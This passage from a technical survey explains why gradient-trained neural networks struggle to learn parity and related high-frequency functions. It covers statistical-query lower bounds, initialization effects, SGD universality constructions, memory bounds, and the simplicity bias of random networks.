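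Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic*, showed that a single input is enough if the frequency is very high. Their target is ψ(ax), where a is a random whole number below A. Waves of different frequencies can be slightly correlated, so the proof uses the Boas–Bellman inequality, a version of Bessel's inequality for functions that are only nearly uncorrelated. The variance is at most about 1/√A, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the network and on ψ. This bound shrinks much more slowly than the one for parity, which halves with each extra bit.

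A small ReLU network was also trained on the sawtooth wave, which returns the fractional part of ax. For large A, the network's squared error never fell below 1/12, the error from always answering ½. This is weak evidence because training made only 100 updates, one for each pass over all 1,000 examples.

The same method applies to multiplication by a secret number a modulo a prime p, where the label is the remainder when ax is divided by p. The gradient's variance is at most about 1/√p, whether the network has to predict the remainder (under the squared loss) or only one of its binary digits. Yet a can be recovered from one example with x ≠ 0 by dividing modulo p. Takhanov and colleagues conclude that a method with approximate gradients needs many more than about p^(1/6) steps to distinguish different values of a. For a 256-bit prime, a size cryptographers use, p^(1/6) is about 7 trillion.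 For p = 97 it is about 2, so the theorem does not explain difficulties with small primes.

These targets all oscillate rapidly. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, proved a similar result for targets that are themselves small neural networks, with Gaussian inputs. For a pair of inputs, their construction with ReLU units is, up to a constant factor,

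[x₁ + x₂]₊ − [x₁ − x₂]₊ − [−x₁ + x₂]₊ + [−x₁ − x₂]₊ = |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|.

This is twice the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|, with a plus sign if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and a minus sign if they have opposite signs. It is a continuous version of two-bit parity. For a set S of k inputs, the network has one hidden unit for each of the 2ᵏ patterns of signs, with output weights equal to the parity of the pattern.

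Flipping the sign of any input in S flips the sign of the network's output, and flipping any other input leaves the output unchanged. If S contains an input that T lacks, flipping that input therefore flips the sign of the product of the two networks' outputs. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to have either sign, so the product averages 0 and the networks are uncorrelated. With m = 2ᵏ hidden units, there are n choose log₂ m such networks. A learner that uses correlational queries, such as gradient descent on the squared loss, needs at least n^(c log m) queries for some constant c, even at a tolerance as small as n^(−c log m). When m grows with n, the number of queries grows faster than any polynomial in n.

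This lower bound holds whatever network the learner trains, even one much larger than the target. Goel and colleagues extended it to all statistical queries when the labels are ±1 and drawn with probabilities that such a network determines. They report that Diakonikolas and colleagues independently proved a stronger bound, exponential in the number of hidden units, for correlational queries.

### One fixed parity

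Like the SQ lower bound, these results concern a target from a large family and do not cover a fixed target such as the full parity. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a suitable LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time, can learn the full parity.

Yet ordinary networks also fail on the full parity. Abbe and Sandon generated images of a 13-by-13 grid, colouring each of the 169 squares black with probability one half, and labelled each image by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on 1,000 images. It learned to label the training images correctly but did no better than random guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination would have needed fewer than 200 images to find the rule.

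One way to prove that a fixed parity is hard to learn is to use the symmetry of the starting weights. If the first-layer weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, renumbering the input bits only renumbers the weights, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Training therefore has the same chance of learning the parity on bits {1, 2, 3} as on {5, 8, 9} or any other set of three. If it can learn one parity on k bits, it can learn every parity on k bits, which is impossible when there are too many of them.

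Abbe and Boix-Adserà, in *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022), turned this into a theorem about gradient descent with the squared loss. They clip the slopes of the network's output to a maximum length R and add Gaussian noise of size τ to each step. For a k-bit parity, the chance that T steps with step size η reduce the loss by more than a negligible amount is at most about

(ηR/2τ) × √(T / (n choose k)).

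With n = 100, a million steps and ηR = 100τ, there are about 10²⁹ sets for k = 50, and the chance of success is below one in a billion. For k = 97 there are only 161,700 sets, and the formula gives a number greater than 1, so it doesn't limit the chance of success. For the full parity there is just one set, and renumbering the bits leaves it unchanged.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà showed that when the starting weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, fully connected networks can weakly learn a function exactly when it has a large enough Fourier coefficient on very few bits or on nearly all of them. Weak learning here means improving on the constant answer 0 by at least an inverse polynomial in n. The full parity meets this condition, and a network with one hidden layer can weakly learn it if its first-layer weights start at values of 0, +1 and −1. Symmetry alone therefore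 cannot explain why the full parity is hard. Abbe and Boix-Adserà left the case of Gaussian starting weights open.

Symmetry does lead to a hardness result for a related function, the sum of all n inputs (coded ±1) modulo 8. If the starting weights are symmetric around zero, flipping the signs of an unknown set of inputs does not change the chance of success. These flips change parity by at most an overall sign, but they turn the sum modulo 8 into many different targets. Learning all of those targets from noisy labels would solve the problem of learning parity with noise. If that problem is as hard as cryptographers assume, even SGD on individual examples cannot learn the sum modulo 8 from noisy labels in polynomial time.

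### Training as a random walk

Shoshani and Shamir proved the first result that covers the full parity with Gaussian starting weights. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. They use the linear loss, also called the correlation loss, which is minus the average of N(x) times the label. It is 0 for a network that always outputs 0 and −1 for a network that computes the parity exactly. Each step uses the population gradient plus Gaussian noise. After T steps the loss is still within e^(−|S|/18) of zero, except with probability at most

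(η√T/(2σ) + T + 2) × e^(−|S|/18),

where η is the step size and σ is the size of both the noise and the starting weights. This holds for every S above a minimum size, so any useful progress takes a number of steps exponential in |S|.

The proof starts from the gradient of a single hidden unit. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is a majority vote of the bits, weighted by the unit's weights. The gradient with respect to the weight on bit i is, up to a factor, the Fourier coefficient of this vote on the set S with i removed, or with i added if S does not contain it. The size of the gradient therefore depends on how large a weighted majority's Fourier coefficients on large sets can be.

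For Gaussian weights, the average squared coefficient on S is below 6e^(−|S|/4), so at |S| = 100 the coefficient's typical size is below 10⁻⁵. An ordinary majority, in which all votes count equally, can have a much larger coefficient. On 101 bits, with outputs coded as 0 and 1, its coefficient on the full set is about 0.04.

To obtain the Gaussian bound, Shoshani and Shamir write the squared coefficient as an average over two independent inputs, x and x′. For each pair, they average over the weights first. The probability that a random weighted vote is positive for both inputs depends only on the angle between them, so it is a power series in x·x′/n. They then multiply each term by the parities of x and x′ and average over both inputs. Terms with powers below |S| involve too few bits to cancel a parity on |S| bits, so they average to zero. The remaining terms have an exponentially small total.

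The gradient is therefore tiny at most, but not all, settings of the weights. To show that training is unlikely to reach the exceptions, Shoshani and Shamir compare it with a modified process that replaces every gradient shorter than e^(−|S|/18) with zero. The noise makes the two processes almost indistinguishable. The modified process is a random walk until it enters a region with a larger gradient. Since a Gaussian random walk has a Gaussian distribution at every step, it has very little chance of being in such a region at any given step. A network with weights drawn from this distribution also has almost no correlation with the parity.

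The constants in the theorem are large. With n = 2,000, 20,000 hidden units, σ = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the theorem applies only if S has at least about 1,380 bits. It proves that the difficulty grows exponentially, but it does not cover the failures people observe at thirty bits.

The linear loss matters because the argument depends on the distribution of the weights staying nearly the same in every direction. Under the squared loss, the hidden units also affect each other's gradients, which can break this symmetry. Shoshani and Shamir could handle the squared loss only for a single ReLU unit. When |S| is even and at least 4, some setting of one unit reduces the loss from 1 to at most 1 − 1/(8|S|²), but under noisy gradient descent the loss stays exponentially close to 1.

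### Starting weights of +1 and −1

The large coefficient of the ordinary majority suggests a way to make the full parity easier to learn. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) initialize each hidden weight to +1 or −1 at random. When they train only the output weights with the linear loss, a wide enough network learns the full parity perfectly in one step of gradient descent.

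If a hidden unit's weights form a pattern r of +1s and −1s, its weighted sum r·x equals n − 2D, where D is the number of positions in which x and r differ. The full parity of x equals the product of the entries of r if D is even, and minus that product if D is odd. The weighted sum therefore determines the parity of x, up to a sign that depends only on r. As a result, every unit's output has the same size of correlation with the parity, about 1/√n, and the first step gives each unit an output weight with the right sign.

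With two bits and no added constants, four hidden units cover all the patterns.

| Pattern r | Output weight after one step | Input on which the unit is active | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | ½ | (+1, +1) | +1 |
| (+1, −1) | −½ | (+1, −1) | −1 |
| (−1, +1) | −½ | (−1, +1) | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | ½ | (−1, −1) | +1 |

Each unit has the value 2 on its own input and 0 on the other three. For larger n, random patterns replace the complete list, and a number of hidden units proportional to n⁴ is enough. The method also works for almost-full parities, which leave out a fixed number of bits, but the required width grows with that number. Abbe and colleagues proved that SGD with the hinge loss learns the full parity in polynomial time when it trains both layers.

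Gaussian starting weights remove this advantage, because the weighted sum no longer indicates whether D is even or odd. Abbe and colleagues proved that noisy gradient descent with the linear loss then fails on every parity of at least n/2 bits. They compare the gradient for the true target with the gradient for random labels, and average the squared difference over the starting weights. If the difference stays small throughout training, training on the parity closely follows training on random labels. The 2017 theorem averages a similar difference over the choice of S instead, so it does not apply to a fixed target.

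They also studied starting weights between the two cases by adding Gaussian perturbations of size s to weights of ±1. Learning the full parity still succeeds with the hinge loss if s is at most a constant divided by n, but fails with the linear loss if s is above some fixed constant. The assumptions behind the results on fixed parities differ in several ways.

| Result | Parities | Loss | Gradient | Network and starting weights |
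|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbe and Boix-Adserà: failure | k and n − k both grow with n | squared | population, clipped, with Gaussian noise | fully connected, any depth; independent and symmetric |
| Shoshani and Shamir: failure | any S above a minimum size | linear | population, with Gaussian noise | one hidden ReLU layer; Gaussian |
| Abbe and colleagues: failure | at least n/2 bits (full parity only for perturbed ±1) | linear | population, with Gaussian noise | one hidden ReLU layer; Gaussian, or ±1 with large perturbations |
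| Abbe and colleagues: success | all but a fixed number of bits | linear | population or batch, with little or no noise | one wide hidden ReLU layer; ±1, training only the output weights |

For s between these two limits, the evidence comes from experiments. Abbe and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on the full parity of 50 bits, using SGD with the hinge loss and batches of 64. Accuracy fell as s increased, with some learning at s = 0.1 and 0.2. With more input bits, the networks did not learn even at these values of s. A rough calculation agrees with this pattern. The perturbations shift a unit's weighted sum by about s√n, and without them the sum's possible values are 2 apart. At n = 50, the shift reaches 2 when s is about 0.28, and for larger n it reaches 2 at a smaller s.

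Training failed with other simple starting weights, both when the researchers set a fraction of the ±1 weights to zero and when they drew the weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2. They conclude that ±1 is a special case.

It is still an open question whether the failure proofs extend to SGD. SGD can be treated as gradient descent with noise, but Shoshani and Shamir's argument does not apply because the noise depends on the current weights and varies by direction. They conjecture that parity is hard for SGD on a very broad class of networks. The class cannot include every network, because specially designed ones can learn any parity with SGD.

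## What is lost when gradients are averaged over examples (from 2018)

Gaussian elimination and gradient descent can start from the same labelled examples but combine them differently. Elimination adds equations modulo 2. With labels coded as ±1, this means multiplying the labels, and the product is the correct label of a new equation about S. A gradient multiplies each label by some function of its input and averages the results. The average no longer shows the separate equations. As the number of examples grows, it approaches a Fourier coefficient, which for a parity is almost always 0.

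The four examples that identified S = {1, 3} earlier show the difference. If a linear model's weights all start at zero, the first gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the average of yxᵢ.

| Example | y | yx₁ | yx₂ | yx₃ | yx₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0110 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1011 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0101 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
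| Average | | 0 | ½ | 0 | −1 |

Elimination recovers S from these rows with certainty. By chance, the averages are 0 for the two bits that matter and large for the two that don't. With more examples, all four averages approach 0.

### How many examples an average needs

As the previous section explained, the choice of S typically changes the gradient by at most about G/2^(n/2), while the sampling noise is about G/√b. The noise is smaller than this change only if b is at least about 2ⁿ. That is about a million examples for 20 bits and 10¹⁵ for 50 bits, whereas Gaussian elimination needs only about 30 and 60 examples. Splitting the examples into many small batches doesn't help if the weights barely move over those batches, because the steps then add up to nearly the same average.

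A gradient for a parity on 200 bits has about the same ratio of signal to noise as a treasure detector that gives a genuine reading of "warmer" or "colder" once in 2¹⁰⁰ uses and a random one otherwise. A treasure hunter would have to compare two spots about 2²⁰⁰ times, or 10⁶⁰, to find out which is closer.

The comparison is inexact in an important way, because the detector's reports contain almost no information, however cleverly the hunter analyses them, whereas the labels of a parity are all correct and each one rules out about half of the remaining candidates for S. The noise appears only when the learner averages over examples. A learner that can still tell the examples apart does not have the hunter's problem, and SGD with small batches might be such a learner.

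### Training on one example at a time

With a batch size of one, each SGD step uses the gradient from a single example, so there is no averaging within a step. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* uses this to prove that SGD can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity. The proof uses a network designed to run the other algorithm while SGD trains the network.

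The network needs a way to record examples in its weights. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, give a construction that shows how one gradient step can do this. In its simplest form, with bits and labels coded as 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. Let the model's output be 1 − w·x, with all weights w at zero. It predicts 1 for every input.
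2. If the label is 1, the prediction is right, so the gradient is zero and the weights stay the same.
3. If the label is 0, the error is 1. The output's slope for wᵢ is −xᵢ, so the gradient of the squared loss is −x, and a step of size 1 changes w from zero to x.

After the example 0101 with label 0, the weights are 0, 1, 0, 1. The network has stored the equation a₂ + a₄ = 0. A second model with output w·x predicts 0 at first and stores examples with label 1 in the same way.

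Some parts of Abbe and Sandon's network carry out fixed computations and are designed so that SGD does not change their weights. Other parts serve as memory, and the fixed parts control how SGD changes their weights. Together they form a computer that writes to its memory through gradient steps. If the fixed parts implement Gaussian elimination, the network collects equations during training, solves them and then predicts the parity of new inputs.

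An example the network already predicts correctly does not change the weights, so the network would learn from a biased selection of examples. Abbe and Sandon solve this problem by adding two random bits to each input, which the network uses to randomize its predictions during training. Learning parity doesn't require these bits, because examples with label 1 are enough to find S.

The starting weights do not contain S and can be computed in polynomial time. The network tolerates a small amount of noise in every weight at every step. For any fixed c, a single network can learn every class of functions that some algorithm learns with at most nᶜ examples and nᶜ time per example. For parity alone, NeurIPS's summary of its reviews of *On the universality of deep learning* (2020) gives a network size of order n² and a depth of order log n.

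SGD is not a statistical query (SQ) algorithm in general, because this network learns parity by SGD in polynomial time and no efficient SQ algorithm can.

### Batch size and gradient precision

Larger batches bring the averaging back. Abbe and Sandon bound the accuracy of gradient descent when each step uses a fresh batch of b examples and adds Gaussian noise of size σ. For a random parity, the accuracy is at most

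½ + (J/σ) × (1/b + 2⁻ⁿ)^(1/4),

where J is the total length of the gradient steps in a run on random labels. If J equals σ and n is large, the limit is 51% for a batch of 100 million and 60% for a batch of 10,000. For a batch of 16 it is 100%, which is no limit at all.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues replaced the random noise with rounding and worked out most of the boundary. In their model, each entry of the gradient lies between −1 and 1, and the procedure rounds it to a multiple of the gradient precision ρ. When an entry lies near the midpoint between two multiples, it may go either way. With d bits of precision, ρ is 2⁻ᵈ. They proved three things about SGD with a fresh batch at each step:

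- If bρ is less than 1/8, then for any learner that uses examples, some network trained by SGD does almost equally well. If the learner runs in polynomial time, the network has polynomial size.
- If bρ² is greater than C log(Tp/δ), SGD can do no more than an SQ learner with Tp queries of tolerance ρ/8. Here T is the number of steps, p the number of weights, δ a small allowance for failure and C a constant.
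- Whatever the batch size, some network trained by SGD can do everything that a given SQ learner can, if ρ is small enough compared with the learner's tolerance.

The first result uses counting. Suppose each weight's slope is the average answer to a yes-or-no question over a batch of b examples, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The true average is then a whole number divided by b. If the error in the slope is less than 1/(2b), rounding the slope to the nearest multiple of 1/b gives the exact average, and therefore the exact number of examples for which the answer is yes.

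The learner can extract a single example from such counts. It first counts the examples in a batch that have label 1, then picks a label at random in proportion to how often each label occurs. In the next batch, it counts the examples with that label and, for each position, how many of them have a 1 there. If exactly one example has the label, the counts for each position are that example's bits. If several do, the learner also picks a value for the first bit in the same way and continues with a new batch. If none do, it tries another batch. On average, it needs at most 10(n + 1) batches per example.

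For instance, let S = {1, 3}, and suppose the learner has picked label 1. The next batch contains 0101, 1001, 1111 and 0000, of which only 1001 has label 1. The fraction with label 1 is ¼. For positions 1 to 4, the fractions with both label 1 and a 1 in that position are ¼, 0, 0 and ¼. The learner recovers 1001 from these fractions and obtains the equation a₁ + a₄ = 1. Errors below 1/8 in the fractions would not change the result.

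This works because all the entries of a gradient are computed from the same batch. There is one entry for every weight, so a single gradient can carry information about all n positions in the same examples. In Ke Yang's version of the SQ model, by contrast, each yes-or-no query gets a fresh sample, and learning parity remains infeasible.

The second result covers batches large enough that the sampling error, about 1/√b, is well below ρ. Rounding then hides the difference between the batch average and the average over the whole distribution, so the lower bound from the 1990s applies in full. With n = 100 and ρ = 1/256, learning parity takes at least about 3 × 10²³ queries, whereas training a million weights for a million steps provides only 10¹².

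The table shows the two boundaries for a million steps, a million weights and a failure allowance of 1%. The theorem does not specify C, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a value of about 130.

| Gradient precision | As strong as any learner from examples, by design | No stronger than SQ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits (ρ = 1/256) | b below 32 | b above about 300 million |
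| 16 bits (ρ = 1/65,536) | b below 8,192 | b above about 2 × 10¹³ |
| 24 bits (ρ about 6 × 10⁻⁸) | b below 2.1 million | b above about 10¹⁸ |

Nobody knows exactly how strong SGD is between the two boundaries, but the values in the last column are far larger than any practical batch size. Limited precision and averaging over a batch are therefore not enough to make realistic SGD an SQ algorithm. If ordinary training behaves like one, the network and its starting weights must be part of the reason.

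### Using the whole training set at every step

Full-batch gradient descent computes each gradient over the same m training examples. Abbe and colleagues proved that it too can match any learner that uses m examples, given the right network and a gradient precision ρ of less than 1/(8m). For a parity on 100 bits, 110 examples are almost certainly enough, so ten bits of precision would do. The average over 110 examples still depends noticeably on each one, and a suitable network can recover them all from a series of gradients.

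When each gradient is averaged over the full training set, the required precision grows by one bit each time the set doubles in size. A fixed precision is enough for any number of examples if training uses small batches of fresh examples instead.

The boundary at which full-batch descent becomes no stronger than SQ is also much higher. It requires mρ² to exceed a constant times Tp log(1/ρ) + log(1/δ), so the number of examples must grow in proportion to steps times weights, instead of to the logarithm of that product. The reason is that each gradient after the first depends on earlier answers about the same examples. The proof must therefore cover every question that the network might go on to ask. Abbe and colleagues leave open whether a larger network could make up for low precision. In practice, people usually draw small batches repeatedly from a fixed training set, and Abbe and colleagues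 expect similar results for that case but do not prove them. (Repeated use of a batch also changes what some ordinary networks can learn, as a later section explains.)

### Memory

A learner that keeps examples apart needs memory to store them. Elimination on n bits may have to hold n equations of n + 1 bits each, although a careful version needs only about n²/4 bits in total. Exhaustive search needs little more than the n bits that hold the current candidate, but it uses exponentially many examples. Jacob Steinhardt, Gregory Valiant and Stefan Wager conjectured that no algorithm could learn parity with both little memory and few examples. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that any algorithm with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples to learn a random parity. A survey, *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), gives a lower bound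 of 2^(n/25) examples. For n = 1,000, a learner with less than 5 kilobytes of memory needs at least a trillion examples.

The theorem allows unlimited computation between examples, but the learner sees each example once and can reuse only what it has stored. The core of the proof covers learners whose memory always amounts to a list of equations about S. Take n = 100 and one particular memory state that amounts to 20 independent equations. To reach this state, the learner must receive, on 20 separate occasions, an example that brings its memory closer to this list. At most 2⁴⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs do so at any moment, so the chance is at most 2⁻⁶⁰ each time, or 2⁻¹²⁰⁰ for any given choice of 20 occasions. In a stream of a million examples, there are fewer than 2⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose the occasions. A memory of 400 bits has only 2⁴⁰⁰ states, so the learner is very unlikely to reach any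 state that amounts to 20 independent equations. The harder part of Raz's proof shows that lists of equations can approximate other ways of using memory.

Neural networks often go through their training data several times. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (Lyu, Tal and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to any fixed number of passes, with constants that weaken very quickly as the number grows. Extra passes help a little, since an algorithm with q passes can succeed with memory proportional to n²/log q.

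Raz's theorem doesn't explain why large networks fail on parity, because their weights provide more memory than its threshold of n²/25 bits for n input bits. The network in the experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had 30 input bits, so the threshold is 36 bits. With 300 hidden units, its first layer alone had 9,000 weights, which hold 288,000 bits at 32 bits each. Even at n = 1,000, the weights connecting every input to just two hidden units hold more bits than the threshold.

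Abbe and Sandon proved a limit that is more relevant to training, on how much memory changes at each step. SGD with single examples fails on random parities if each step updates far fewer than n weights and each weight has about log n bits, however many weights the network has in total. The limit doesn't apply to their own construction, which updates a number of weights proportional to n at each step, enough to store a whole example. It doesn't apply to ordinary SGD either, because ordinary SGD usually updates most of the weights at every step.

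### Ordinary networks

Neither batch size, precision nor memory rules out learning parity by SGD, but the networks that succeed have a learning algorithm built into their starting weights. Abbe and colleagues write that their construction "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice". They add that the result does not mean one particular network can learn everything learnable, which standard cryptographic assumptions rule out.

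An ordinary network with random starting weights has no built-in procedure for solving equations. It can store examples, as Abbe and Sandon's network did when it memorized its grid images without learning to label new ones. Those images were far more than enough to determine the rule, so the network seems to have had the information and the space to hold it, but no way to combine the examples modulo 2.

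Smaller batches don't supply that operation. SGD adds each gradient to the weights, so if the steps are small, the total change over many steps is close to a sum over many examples, even with a batch size of one. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* includes a theorem consistent with this about SGD on single examples. It assumes slight Gaussian noise in the starting weights and at each step, and a loss that varies smoothly with the weights. If the number of steps is inversely proportional to the step size, then as n grows and the step size slowly shrinks, accuracy on a random parity tends to 50%. The noise at each step can be much smaller than the step. The theorem doesn't apply to the designed network because its training uses steps of constant size, so one example can have a lasting effect.

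For ordinary networks, the SQ lower bounds are therefore a good guide in practice, but nobody has proved that they always apply. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that SGD cannot learn parity in polynomial time from random starting weights, even without added noise. A proof would have to use some property of ordinary starting weights that the designed networks lack. Abbe and colleagues point to two candidates from other work. One is a network output close to zero at the start, which can greatly change what gradient descent is able to learn. The other is a set of regularity conditions on the network and its starting weights, under which gradient training learns only functions with a certain hierarchical structure.

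## Do networks favour short descriptions, and is that enough? (from 2018)

Parity has a very short description, yet ordinary networks usually fail to learn it. This seems to conflict with a line of research since 2018 that explains the success of neural networks by a preference for functions with short descriptions. Networks often have many more weights than training examples and can fit even random labels, so fitting the data does not explain why a trained network predicts well on new inputs. The network must also have an inductive bias that suits the data.

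### The functions of random networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for this bias in untrained networks. They drew weights at random, recorded which function the network computed, and repeated this up to ten billion times. The network had seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output bit. Seven bits allow 128 inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the network can produce almost all of them.

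Some functions came up over and over in the ten billion draws. If every function were equally likely, the draws would almost certainly have given ten billion different functions. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1/(89r), a formula with no adjustable constants. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1% and the least common about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹. These probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws are enough to check only about the first eight. Gaussian and uniform weights gave nearly the same curve of probability against rank.

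The frequent functions all had low Lempel–Ziv (LZ) complexity. This measure estimates description length by reading the string of answers from left to right and counting the stretches that have not occurred before. A string of 128 zeros has almost none, while a random string has many. The result agrees with a general bound that Camargo and Louis had derived with Kamal Dingle:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

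Here P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, and K(f) is the estimated description length. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1 and b = 0, a function of complexity 20 has a probability of at most one in a million, and a function of complexity 100 has a probability of at most about 10⁻³⁰.

A coding argument explains where such a bound comes from. Someone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights can, in principle, list every function with its probability and give each one a codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable functions. A function with probability 1/1,000 gets about ten bits. A program that contains the architecture, the weight distribution and the codeword can then reconstruct the function. If the network itself is simple to describe, every probable function therefore has a short description. (Strictly, this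 version assumes a finite number of weight settings. True description length is also uncomputable, which is why the experiments use LZ complexity.)

Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained the network on targets of varying LZ complexity, and its error on unseen inputs was higher for more complex targets. A four-layer convolutional network with random weights, applied to 1,000 CIFAR10 images, showed a similar link between probability and simplicity under another measure of complexity.

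### Short descriptions that networks miss

The coding argument gives an upper bound on P(f) but no lower bound, so a short description does not guarantee a high probability. A short program may compute a function by steps that a network cannot imitate efficiently, and then few settings of the weights compute it. Random draws typically give functions whose probability is close to the bound, but this does not show that functions which are hardly ever drawn are also close to it.

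Parity is a natural candidate for such a function. With inputs and outputs coded as 0 and 1, the outputs of the full parity, listed in order, begin 0110 1001 1001 0110. Each time the list doubles in length, the new half is the old half with every bit flipped. The number of new stretches in an LZ count therefore grows only in proportion to n, compared with roughly 2ⁿ/n for a random function. But Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlates with measures of how much its output changes when the input changes. These measures roughly agree with LZ complexity on most functions, but they disagree completely on parity, which has low LZ complexity and is as sensitive to input changes as a function can be.

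One can also argue directly that random networks rarely compute a large parity. Suppose the sign of a network's output matches the parity on S for every input. The output times the parity is then always positive, so the output's Fourier coefficient on S equals its average absolute value. In random networks, the coefficient is far smaller than this. The calculation by Shoshani and Shamir described earlier implies that for a single threshold unit with Gaussian weights, the average squared coefficient on a set of 100 bits is below 10⁻¹⁰. Adding up many such units with random output weights does not increase the parity's share of the total. For seven bits the bound is too weak to be useful, and one would have to count how often random networks compute parity.

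Some of the exceptions are functions with low sensitivity. The identity function, which copies a string of input bits to the output, has a tiny program, and its output changes smoothly with the input. Yet a fully connected network that learns to copy binary numbers from odd examples only does not reliably copy even ones. The last bit of an odd number is always 1, so "copy the last bit" and "always answer 1" fit the data equally well. A programmer would prefer to copy it, because one rule then covers every position. The network has separate weights for each position and no compact way to express "output i equals input i", so learning to copy the other bits does not help it copy the last one. The same difficulty affects recognising palindromes, where the rule compares each bit with its mirror image.

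A program can repeat a step a thousand times with one loop, whereas a feed-forward network needs a separate copy of the step for each repetition. The network's bias therefore looks more like a preference for small circuits than for short programs. Every small circuit has a fairly short description, but some short programs require large circuits. Researchers who stress the bias towards simplicity accept such exceptions, and the design of new architectures can be seen as an attempt to make more short rules easy for a network to express.

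### Does training pick functions in the same proportions?

The bias of random networks matters in practice only if trained networks share it. One learner that would share it draws weights at random until the network fits every training example, then keeps that network. This is Bayesian sampling, where the prior is each function's probability before any data and the posterior is its probability after fitting the data. Functions that fit the data keep their relative probabilities, so the random network's bias among them is unchanged.

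Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared this ideal learner with SGD. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment from different random starting weights, stopping each one when it first classified the whole training set correctly. They treated each pattern of labels that the trained networks gave a fixed test set as a function, and counted how often SGD reached it. They estimated the Bayesian probability of the same function using Gaussian processes, which describe the outputs of random networks in the limit of infinite width.

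The two probabilities agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and LSTM networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data. They also agreed for common variants of SGD, such as Adam. The Bayesian probabilities of functions that fit the training set varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD nearly always found one of the few most probable functions. Mingard and colleagues conclude that inductive bias comes mainly from the network, and that the optimiser, batch size and learning rate matter less.

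This is a correlation, and the real cause might be some other property that random and trained networks share. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this by changing the prior. They used ten-layer networks on seven-bit functions, with tanh units, which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1. Increasing the spread of the random weights weakens such a network's bias towards simple functions. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the rest. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the other inputs.

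With a small spread, SGD generalised well on simple targets and typically found functions even simpler than the target. With eight times the spread, it made many more errors on simple targets and typically found functions that were too complex. On very complex targets both networks did badly. The bias of the network with the larger spread was too weak, even though its simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function.

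This is because complex functions are far more numerous than simple ones. There are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, so if each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. The first network's results were close to this. If the probability instead falls as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 are together about a thousand times more likely than functions of complexity 20.

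Mingard, Rees and colleagues also predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by (1 − ε)ᵐ, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random examples. They estimated ε from the best few functions at each level. The predictions matched the main trends in SGD's results for both networks and several training set sizes. This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlations because they changed the prior and the trained networks changed with it.

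### Where random sampling and gradient descent differ

On this view, the volume of weight settings that compute a function largely predicts whether training will find it. Opponents object that SGD moves in small steps rather than drawing weights at random, so it needs a path along which partial versions of the function already reduce the loss. A function could occupy enough volume for a Bayesian sampler to find it and still have no such path.

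Parity makes this objection precise. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a theorem that limits the expected error ε of a Bayesian sampler after m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1),

where P is the probability that a random network fits all m examples. If the target is a parity, P is at least the probability that a random network computes that parity. It may be extremely small, but it enters only through its logarithm.

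Suppose a network has 30 input bits and 31 hidden units, and its 992 weights are random whole numbers from −128 to 127. The zigzag construction from the first section fits in this network for any S, so a random draw computes a given parity with probability at least 2⁻⁷⁹³⁶. By the theorem, about 53,000 examples are enough, with 99% confidence, to bring the sampler's expected error below 10%. By contrast, as noted earlier, a gradient must be averaged over about a billion examples before the influence of a typical S is detectable, and with limited precision gradient descent fails on almost all large parities even with unlimited data.

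So the two kinds of learning cannot agree in general. The sampler in this example is impractical, since it might need 2⁷⁹³⁶ draws to find a network that fits. But it shows that parity's small volume alone cannot explain why gradient training fails when there are plenty of examples. With a small training set, both views may predict failure, because the sampler could also be more likely to return some more common function that happens to fit. Experiments in which a network memorises a few hundred parity examples therefore do little to settle the dispute.

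The objection also covers functions that no efficient method can learn. A small circuit with a secret key can produce labels that look random to anyone without the key. Given enough examples, a Bayesian sampler over networks large enough to contain the circuit would learn to predict the labels. If SGD always matched the sampler, it could break ciphers that cryptographers believe are secure.
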